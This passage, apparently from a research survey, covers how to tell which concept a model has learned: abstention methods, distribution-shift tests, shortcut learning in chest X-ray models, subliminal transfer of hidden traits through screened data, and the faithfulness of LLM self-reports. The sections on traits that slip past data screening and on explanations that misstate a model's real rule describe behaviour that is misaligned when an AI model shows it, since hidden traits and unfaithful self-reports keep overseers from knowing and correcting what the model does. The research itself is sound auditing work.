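4. Repeat the search on the remaining cases until it finds no such rule.

Suppose h is "sunny" in the tank example. The search finds "tank", which agrees with h on all the training photographs and disagrees on 55% of the test photographs. Rejectron abstains on those and answers the other 45% correctly. If h were "tank", the intended concept, Rejectron would abstain on the same 55%, because the search would then find "sunny".

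The guarantee limits the sum of how often the system answers wrongly on the test distribution and how often it abstains on the training distribution. With n cases from each distribution, this sum is very likely to be at most roughly √(D/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This holds however different the distributions are, and a similar guarantee holds even if an opponent who knows h picks the test cases. A tenfold improvement takes about a hundred times as much data, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this. In ordinary learning, where the distributions are the same, the error shrinks like D/n, so the same improvement takes about ten times as much data. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) describes the guarantee from Goldwasser and colleagues as the first abstention guarantee for every set of rules with a finite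 VC dimension.

The unlabelled test cases are essential because some problems are visible only when many cases are examined together. A spammer who finds one picture that fools a filter can send it a thousand times. Each copy may look ordinary by itself, but a thousand copies stand out in a region with few training pictures. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and then gave it a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. A version of their algorithm that needs no training labels abstained mostly on the capitals.

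There is no such limit on how often the system abstains on the test distribution, so it may abstain on most of the cases people need it for. The guarantee also assumes that H contains the correct rule and that this rule stays the same between training and use. If even the best rule is wrong on 1% of cases in each distribution, no algorithm can guarantee much less than about 10% errors and abstentions, again ignoring constants. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where abstentions would fall mainly on one group, such as people with dark skin when the system was trained on light-skinned faces.

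Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, studied learners that accept or reject the test distribution as a whole. Such a learner receives labelled training cases and unlabelled test cases. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

- Soundness: if it accepts, its classifier has an error of at most ε on the test distribution.
- Completeness: if the two distributions of cases are the same, it accepts.

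One of their methods compares averages in the training and test data, such as the average of each feature and of each product of features, and rejects if any differ too much. In the tank example, if each feature is +1 when present and −1 when absent, the average product of "tank" and "sunny" is 1 on the training distribution and −0.1 on the test distribution, so the learner would reject.

This approach makes no assumption about how the test cases are distributed, and for some sets of rules it runs much faster than any known way of computing the divergence. But most of the results require the training distribution to be Gaussian or uniform, and they cover rules such as linear thresholds and decision trees but not neural networks. If no rule fits both distributions perfectly, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to λ, which is provably unavoidable. The learner may also reject a test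 distribution on which its classifier would have done well, because completeness guarantees acceptance only when the test distribution is the same as the training distribution.

### Two studies of chest X-rays

Zech and colleagues described the pneumonia detector that learned to recognise hospitals. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals.

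Much of the higher score came from identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a rule that ranked X-rays only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above NIH, scored 0.861. The network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Networks trained on just one hospital's X-rays scored about the same on that hospital (0.802 and 0.750). Anyone with the original data could have noticed this by scoring the two hospitals separately, before obtaining any X-rays from Indiana.

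A separate network's ability to identify the hospital from an image shows only that the image contains that information. To test whether pneumonia detectors use it, Zech and colleagues built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two sources, and trained a network on each group. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia. The groups differed only in how those cases were divided between the two sources.

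| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the same two sources | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was informative, the networks did better on the original sources and worse in Indiana, whichever source had more pneumonia. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the scores in the last column are imprecise. The results are still good evidence that the networks used the hospital, because the researchers changed how informative it was and kept the other known factors nearly constant.

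DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a case even closer to the tank story. Several published COVID-19 detectors were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. They built a similar dataset with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. Their networks did well on held-back images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data, where the positive and negative images came from the same region, also did much worse on the first dataset.

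The researchers tested several possible causes of the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop. The original networks still showed it when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in labelling did not explain it. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an answer, often highlighted the image edges and the markers that show the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained a generative network to turn negative images into convincing positives and the reverse. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and the borders. This method shows how two sets of images differ without anyone having to describe the difference in words.

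DeGrave and colleagues got their decisive evidence by editing the images. In one pair, they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and no more than about four of those swaps changed either image's odds as much.

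DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays through the body (front to back or back to front) about as well in the new data as in the old. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it and still score well at the new hospital.

### Predicting what fine-tuning will teach

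Developers often fine-tune a language model on a few thousand examples and want to know beforehand what else it will learn from them. They know all the training data, but the test distribution includes almost anything a user might ask.

One method uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that one can measure how far each training example's activations depart from the base model's along such a direction. An example with a large departure is likely to shift the model towards the trait. The method can flag examples that a language model reading the data would judge harmless, but it only tests for traits that someone has chosen to look for.

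Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the size of the change. They ran the untrained model (the one before fine-tuning) on the training examples and averaged its activations at the end of each example. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" The four training sets came from earlier work on hidden biases, and people and language models had screened out anything visibly related to the target. For a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, the share of answers that named the target was as follows:

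| Target | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Searching for keywords and asking GPT-4o to judge the data detected nothing in any of the four sets. The new method is clearly better, and for the panda data it took about 450 seconds of computing time, against 2,519 for fine-tuning. But it badly underestimated the effect on Reagan and got the direction wrong for New York. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result as the prediction. If "best" means closest to the outcome, a developer could not make that choice before fine-tuning the model.

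The New York result may depend partly on the comparison. Fine-tuning on ordinary data, with no bias towards New York, lowered the share to 0.8%, so the biased data may have raised it slightly relative to that baseline. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with animal preferences, which drifted up or down during fine-tuning even when the data had no intended bias. Initially stronger preferences fluctuated more (a correlation of 0.87 across 60 cases with number sequences as training data). A test of what a dataset teaches therefore needs a control model, fine-tuned in the same way on data without the trait.

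### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The hidden biases in these datasets are examples of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every output that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats much more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

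No one reading these numbers would guess that training on them produces a preference for cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction acts much like a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, added to the teacher's activations. The pattern makes the teacher favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it produces. A student that starts from the same weights can match those numbers by learning a similar pattern, which makes it favour cats too. In a different model, the same change in the numbers does not correspond to the same pattern, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between different models.

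Interventions support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the pattern from the teacher while it generated numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they reversed the change that fine-tuning had made in a student along the learned direction, more than half of the behaviour disappeared. They could also predict which of 16 animal preferences would transfer. Those that did were mostly ones for which adding the pattern to the original model changed its stated favourite. Adding the pattern had no effect for four animals, and none of those preferences transferred.

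The signal is also concentrated in a few fragments of the teacher's output. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more likely each fragment was with the trait than without it. In an average sequence from a teacher with a preference for owls, five fragments accounted for 67% of the total difference. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the weight changes such data would cause correlate with the teacher's steering vector, and they suggest using this to audit data. Like the methods above, this audit depends on the model used, because the same numbers may be harmless to another one.

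Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is fragile because it depends on LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of additional ones, controlled by a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues likewise found it only with low-rank training. That makes it a smaller danger when all the weights are trained, although Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose method is not public.

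The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one experiment, the original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning, the student named them in 50.4% of answers when the conversation began with the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when it began with no instructions. An investigator who left out the standard instructions would have missed most of the increase.

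### The limits of comparing data

A network can learn the wrong concept even when its training set matches the test distribution. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays of the condition therefore show the tube, which is easier to detect than the collapse. If this is true at every hospital, a two-sample test will find no difference and a network that detects tubes will score well everywhere. But it will miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

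A gap shows where the learned concept is untested, but not which concept the system learned. If four networks were trained on the same tank photographs and each followed a different one of the four rules, comparing the training data with the test distribution would give the same groups, the same bound of 0.55 and the same abstentions for all of them. Finding out which network follows which rule would require running them on photographs of tanks on cloudy days and empty scenes on sunny days, or finding evidence in the networks themselves.

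## Asking the system what rule it follows

A tank detector outputs only "yes" or "no", but a language model can answer questions about itself, so people can ask it which rule it follows. The answer is a self-report, a system's statement about its own rule, state or behaviour. A self-report is faithful if it agrees with what the system does.

Suppose a model that takes both pictures and text as input sorts the photographs from the four-rule tank example, and has learned the rule "tank and sunny". An investigator asks which rule it follows, and the model answers that it accepts any photograph with a tank in it. To score this answer, the investigator has a person who hasn't seen the model's decisions apply the stated rule to new photographs. The person and the model agree on every photograph from the training distribution, so those photographs can't reveal that the stated rule is wrong. On the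 test distribution they agree on 70% of the photographs, and they disagree on every cloudy tank.

The investigator has to ask for a rule that someone else could apply. An answer such as "I consider the whole scene" can't be wrong, because it predicts nothing. If the conversation already contains the model's earlier decisions, the model can work out a rule from them, as any reader could. It is better to ask in a new conversation and to run each test case in its own separate conversation.

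*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, notes that a model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice, so a single answer and explanation are not enough. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate, so a model that explains every decision may not behave like the one people normally use.

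### Why the rule should be arbitrary

If the model had learned "tank", its answer would have been correct, but this would not show that it knew anything about itself, because anyone told that the system was a tank detector would have given the same answer. To test whether a model can report its own rule, researchers need a rule that common sense would not suggest.

Researchers can get such a rule by choosing it at random. Suppose they train many copies of a model to choose between flats, and for each copy they draw random weights for ceiling height, natural light and distance from a station, so one copy might prefer low ceilings. A person guessing the weights from general knowledge would do no better than chance on average, so if the copies describe their assigned weights well, they must be using something they learned in training.

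An investigator can't choose the rule a deployed system follows, but can compare the system's self-report with a control. The investigator gives a different model a description of the task, but no information about the system, and has it propose a rule too. If that rule predicts the system's behaviour as well as the self-report does, the self-report has added nothing to common sense.

### Rules about lizards

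*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces ArticulateRules, a dataset built from 29 kinds of arbitrary rule. Each input is a string of five words or numbers, labelled "True" or "False" by a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "the second word is 'fire'". The model reads a list of labelled strings, then either labels a new one or states the rule. The researchers also accepted a stated rule that differed from the intended one if it described the model's labels on a wide range of strings.

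Ordinary strings leave some of these rules ambiguous. If every input is in lower case, the labels can't show whether "DOG" counts as "dog". So the researchers altered strings in 15 ways, for instance by changing the capitalization, misspelling "receive" or splitting "frog" into "fro g".

Even a perfect score on all of these strings would not prove that a model uses the intended rule. Sherburn and colleagues point out that it could be using "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a word they made up. The same difficulty arises with rules that differ from "tank" on a single photograph, and no finite number of tests can remove it. The researchers settled for a close match, such as 90% accuracy on kinds of alteration not seen in training. But an investigator who suspects that someone has trained a secret trigger word into a model is looking for this sort of exception.

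The researchers did most of this work by June 2023, so the results describe older models. They scored each model on the three kinds of rule that it applied most accurately. When the models had to state the rule in their own words, Curie, a small version of GPT-3, succeeded 1% of the time, the full GPT-3 7% and GPT-4 72%. When the models had to choose between two statements of the rule, GPT-4 was always right and the others did no better than chance.

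GPT-4's score is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears. The labelled strings were still in the prompt when GPT-4 stated the rule, so it could have worked out the rule from them, as a person would, regardless of how it had produced its own labels. Sherburn and colleagues therefore describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for faithful self-explanation.

GPT-3 was also fine-tuned until it classified more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for ten rules. In 200 attempts, it never correctly stated any of these rules in its own words. After further fine-tuning on correct explanations, it still scored 0% on seven of the rules and above 15% on only one.

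The model seems to follow rules that it can't report, but in some cases it may have been following something messier than the rule it failed to state. When the researchers left one kind of alteration out of the training and then tested the model on it, accuracy exceeded 90% on all ten rules for one kind, on six for another and on only three for a third (Markdown formatting).

### Describing what fine-tuning has taught

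Later models did better on a harder version of the task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour and then asked them about themselves. The models could describe the behaviour, although the training had never included self-descriptions. Models fine-tuned on risky betting strategies, for example, became more likely to describe themselves with words such as "risky". The prompt did not contain the training examples, so these models, unlike GPT-4 in the ArticulateRules test, could not have worked out the answer by reading them there.

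*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that LoRA fine-tuning at rank 1, its smallest setting, was enough to produce this effect. Adding a single steering vector to the activations reproduced the whole behavioural effect. The vectors differed between domains, so there was no sign of one general mechanism for self-description.

A simple explanation compatible with these results is that fine-tuning adds a pattern to the activations that makes the model more likely both to choose risky options and to describe itself as "risky". The self-report would then be faithful even if the model had no general ability to examine its own choices. Concept injection tests that ability more directly. Researchers add a known pattern to the activations and ask the model whether it notices anything.

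In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report quantities as well as traits. They fine-tuned models to choose between options using randomly assigned weights, much as in the example of the flats, and then asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute. An investigator can check such a report by showing the model many pairs of options, finding the weights that best account for its choices, and comparing these with the weights it reported. Plunkett and colleagues found that the reports were accurate, and that fine-tuning the models to explain their choices made the reports more accurate.

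The improvement extended to decisions that the models had not learned through the experimenters' fine-tuning. This result matters most to an investigator, who wants to know about rules that nobody assigned. But the weights behind those decisions were not drawn at random, so common sense, rather than introspection, could again explain the result.

Training a model to report on itself can also change what it reports on. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to predict a measure of their own acquiescence, the tendency to agree. All of them became much better at predicting it, but the fine-tuning also shifted the tendency. Suppose a model agrees with 60% of statements and learns to report 60%, while the same training lowers its actual rate to 45%. Its report matches the training target but no longer describes the model. Researchers therefore have to measure the model's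 behaviour again after training and compare the report with that. The paper concludes overall that models' self-descriptions are generic, as one would expect if they came mostly from common sense.

### Asking for the smallest change

A model's stated reasons may identify the right features without showing where the concept's boundary lies. A user can ask about the boundary by requesting the smallest change to a case that would flip the decision. If a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, a doctor might ask what would have made the rating low, and the model might answer that a blood pressure of 110 would have.

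In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers are true. They built three tasks with two to four features each: predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could collect a model's decision on every one and find the smallest change to an input that would flip the decision.

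They counted an answer as valid if the changed input flipped the model's decision in a new conversation, and as minimal if no input closer to the original would have flipped it. They measured closeness with Gower's distance, which divides the difference on each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. With two features, for example, changing only one of them, by half its range, gives a distance of 0.25.

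When the researchers asked only for a change that would flip the decision, the answers were usually valid but uninformative. Asked to change a house so that the model would predict a price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house possible 46% of the time, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That flipped the decision but revealed almost nothing about how large a house had to be for o3 to predict that price.

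When asked for the smallest change, the models made changes that were too small. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across the three tasks, the seven models named the exact smallest change in 14.9% of cases on average, and none exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, mostly in tests on one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Twenty rewordings of the request gave much the same result, and so did three other measures of distance. The boundary was also stable. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91.4% of the invalid answers remained invalid under every wording. This suggests that the models could not predict their own decisions on nearby inputs.

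The test is demanding, and no humans took it for comparison. A doctor who can recognise high-risk patients might also struggle to name the exact blood pressure at which her judgement would change. The results show that an investigator shouldn't trust a model's stated threshold, but they don't show that models misreport which features matter. Checking a stated threshold takes only one more query in a new conversation.

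### Correct definitions, wrong applications

If a concept has an ordinary name, an investigator might ask the model to define it and take a good definition as a sign that the model has learned it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inference works for people but not for models.

Mancoridis and colleagues make an argument that resembles the earlier one about version spaces. People can misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. Someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake every time. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people have. They call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. A model may misunderstand in ways that no person does, so it can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the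 wrong concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the legendary fake villages.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" (Mancoridis et al., 2025) tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, generating new ones and editing existing ones. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then wrote lines that did not follow it. The overall "potemkin rates", which measure failure to apply correctly defined concepts, were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing.

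The classification rate is on a different scale from the other two. Random guessing is right half the time in classification, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 correspond to guessing. The models therefore misclassified about 28% of the examples. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the figures, and halves all three. But according to the original paper, only the classification figures were doubled, so the error rates for generation and editing are 40%, not 20%.

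The post's other objections are stronger. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition is not a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter keystone, which also required several correct classifications, and the models' performance on further examples improved only modestly. But they did not measure how often people make the same errors, so their results can't show that the models' misunderstandings are unlike ours. An investigator, however, needs only the narrower finding that a correct definition was a poor guide to how these models applied the concept.

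A model's definition of "haiku" also describes the public concept, which the model could have learned from a dictionary, rather than whatever rule it uses to sort poems. The ABAB example suggests that the two can differ within one model. To test for this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether its own output was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, ranging from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. An investigator can run this check without an answer key. Frequent contradictions suggest that the model uses different rules for producing examples and for judging them, in which case it has no single learned concept to report.

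### Explanations that describe another process

Newer models can also state rules that they don't follow. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 tasks, with patterns such as circles, spirals and checkerboards. In each task, they gave the model 60 labelled points on a plane and had it label a grid of new points and state its rule. They then drew the boundary that each stated rule implied. In six tasks, both the predictions and the stated rule matched the true pattern. In four, the predictions largely matched it but the rule did not. In the other ten, neither did.

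The four tasks are the clearest evidence that the stated rules and the predictions diverged, because in the ten failures both could have been wrong in the same way. The researchers also judged the matches qualitatively. The divergence may have occurred because the model works similarly to a method that gives each new point the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, and so has no short rule to report. The researchers found that the model's predictions agreed with this method on 91% of the grid.

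A stated rule can also predict every answer and still misdescribe how the system produces them. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its training text contains many descriptions of that method and presumably few of the one it used.

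The schoolbook rule gives the right sum, so comparing it with the model's answers would not have revealed that the model calculates differently. The model's report was faithful only in the loose sense that it fit the answers. Many researchers reserve the word "faithful" for explanations that reflect the actual reasoning process. The two methods may fail on different problems. For example, someone who believed the model's account might expect the model to handle very long numbers as reliably as short ones.

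*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) checked explanations in the stricter sense on a larger scale. The researchers used questions that need an intermediate step, such as the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. To answer "Sweden", a model would normally have to identify Ingmar Bergman first. They noted which intermediate name the model's explanation gave, then used a tool that translates activations into words to check whether that name appeared while the model processed the question. Among correctly answered questions, the name appeared in 48% of cases for the smallest of the three Gemma 2 models tested and 69% for the largest.

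Some of the remaining explanations may have been accurate, because the tool could have missed a name that was there. In other cases the model may have gone directly from the film to the country and supplied the director only when it had to explain its answer. A match also does not prove that an explanation is accurate, since a name can appear in the activations without contributing to the answer.

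### Evidence that explanations help

For several years, the usual test of a model's stated reasoning was to add a cue to the prompt, such as a hint, that pushed the model towards a particular answer, and to check whether its explanation mentioned the cue. Models often left it out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this test is becoming less useful because newer models fall for such cues less often. The test also counts only failures, whereas they wanted to measure how much a typical explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour.

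In their experiment, a model answers a question, such as whether a certain patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, learns the answer and has to predict what the first model will decide about another patient, who differs in one or two features. The predictor does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

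(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they make up 9 of the 30 missing percentage points, a gain of 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they misled the predictors.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Both cases in each pair came from the same dataset, because artificially editing a case can produce a medically impossible patient. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. Across datasets, the average gain ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. There are early signs that explanations become more faithful in the later stages of training.

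Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To control for this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family:

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
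| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues interpret this as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model has information about itself that an observer could not get from its inputs and outputs. Some of the advantage could come from written reasoning available only to the model itself, but the Gemma models had an advantage without any such reasoning.

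The same table suggests that common sense accounts for most of the gain, since an explanation from an unrelated model provided between 88% and 95% of it. The source of the explanation therefore hardly matters to someone who wants a rough idea of how a model will treat similar cases. The small remainder is the important part for someone who suspects that the model has learned a shortcut, because an unrelated model's explanation will usually describe the intended concept instead.

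Explanations can also mislead badly. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Both decisions fit a rule of sparing the women, which the explanation did not mention. This example was not typical. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex or race did. This suggests that misleading explanations come more from models' trouble describing how they use relevant features than from hiding prejudice.

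These results are compatible with the earlier findings about decision boundaries. An explanation that mentions blood pressure can help predict the decision for a patient whose blood pressure is much lower, even if the model can't identify the reading at which its decision would change. Mayne, Kang and colleagues also note that their score is an average, which may not be enough where a single failure would be serious. They add that the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

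Another difficulty is that language models used as predictors can guess many of a classifier's errors without any information about the classifier. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of small text classifiers, with and without various explanations. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. On several datasets, the predictors scored above 70% when given only the names of the classes, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors.

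Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly. In one test, the predictors had to predict how a classifier would sort biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. They did equally well whether the explanation connected "dentist" with teeth and dental degrees or listed academic terms that counted against "dentist". Hiding the names of the classes forced the predictors to use the explanations, but then the best-scoring explanation only revealed which name belonged to which label.

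Mayne, Kang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by subtracting the accuracy that predictors reach without explanations. Without this subtraction, a high score for predicting a model's behaviour is weak evidence about the explanation's value. If their predictors also tended to ignore the explanations, the true value of the explanations could be higher than the reported gains. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong, because these best show what is particular to it. An investigator looking for a shortcut would therefore test a self-report mainly on cases where the system behaves unexpectedly.

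### Teaching the model a word for the concept

All of these methods require the model to describe its rule in existing words, but some concepts may not have any. Hewitt's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes neologism learning, which he developed with Robert Geirhos, Oyvind Tafjord and Been Kim. Researchers give the model a new word for a concept and then ask the model to define the word.

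A language model represents each word in its input as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add an invented word, written "~concept", and collect responses that share some property. They train the model to produce such responses whenever a prompt ends with "Give me a ~concept answer." The training adjusts only the new word's embedding, so whatever the model learns about the property has to be in that one list of numbers.

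In an early experiment, the responses were all single, terse sentences. When the researchers asked the model, Gemma-3-4B, for synonyms of the new word, one of its suggestions was "lack". They had hoped for something like "concise" and considered this a failure. They then replaced the new word with "lack" and asked for a tiramisu recipe with "a lack answer". The model replied with little more than a list of ingredients and an instruction to repeat. Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone, so "lack" defined the new word better than the researchers' own description did.

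This test, called plug-in evaluation, measures a definition's effect on the model, so a definition that only sounds right will fail. The test is especially useful for longer definitions. After learning a word from a set of incorrect answers, Gemma described such answers as incomplete, incoherent, and sometimes with many missing words or random characters. Incorrect answers don't have to have any of these flaws, and a reader can't tell from the description alone which parts reflect the word's effect on the model.

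But a definition can pass the test and still be useless to people. Nobody would guess that "lack" means "terse", and Hewitt calls such words machine-only synonyms. The word had a similar effect on a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its meaning was not entirely specific to Gemma. Hewitt also notes that no one has yet worked out under what conditions models can describe a concept this way.

Neologism learning reveals what a model learns from a set of examples, which may not be a rule it already follows. To study an existing classifier, an investigator could train the new word on cases the classifier accepts. But if all the photographs a tank detector accepted showed tanks in sunshine, they would be as ambiguous as the original training data. A definition that passed the plug-in test would then describe the new word without showing which rule the detector follows.

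## Checking whether a self-report comes from the system's internal state

A self-report can be faithful by coincidence. Suppose a model has learned the concept "tank" and reports that it looks for tanks. It may give that report only because its instructions mention tanks. A self-report is grounded if the internal state or process it describes caused the report. If this model's report were grounded, changing the rule it learned would change the report.

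People's explanations of their own behaviour can be ungrounded too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the rightmost pair, but none gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own choices with the same common-sense theories they would use to explain a stranger's. These theories are often right, so a correct explanation doesn't show that the person observed the cause.

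### What counts as introspection

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) reserve the word "introspection" for self-reports that are both faithful and grounded. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) had defined it in much the same way, as an accurate report with a causal link to the state it describes. Their example was a model that estimates its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. A high temperature produces odd text, so the model can infer that its temperature is high by reading what it has written.

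Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) objected that anyone else who read the text could draw the same conclusion. They require privileged access in a strict sense, meaning that the model's report must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, set four conditions. For Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a report demonstrates introspective awareness if it meets all of these:

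- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is true.
- Grounding: if the state were different, the description would change accordingly.
- Internality: the state influences the report inside the network, and not through text that the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in this state before it puts that fact into words.

The fourth condition is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model to make it more likely to output the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin with the usual "I am thinking about", then add "love" because of the stimulation. The report would be true and the state would have caused it, but the model would not have registered anything about itself until it finished the sentence. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that models meet this condition.

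In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a similar condition, which they call second-order computation. A mechanism that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large would be grounded and might be very reliable, but it would resemble a thermostat more than an observer of its own mind. They concede that they have no direct test for second-order computation. Better evidence would be a signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, that the model also uses for other purposes such as hedging its answers, and that researchers can separate from simple cues such as the size of the activations.

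The last condition matters to someone who wants to know whether models have anything like human self-awareness. Finding out which concept a system has learned doesn't require it, just as a thermometer is useful even though it doesn't represent its own states. It does require grounding, since an ungrounded report stays the same when the rule changes. Privileged access matters for a practical reason, which is that without it, anything learned by asking the system could be learned just as easily by watching it.

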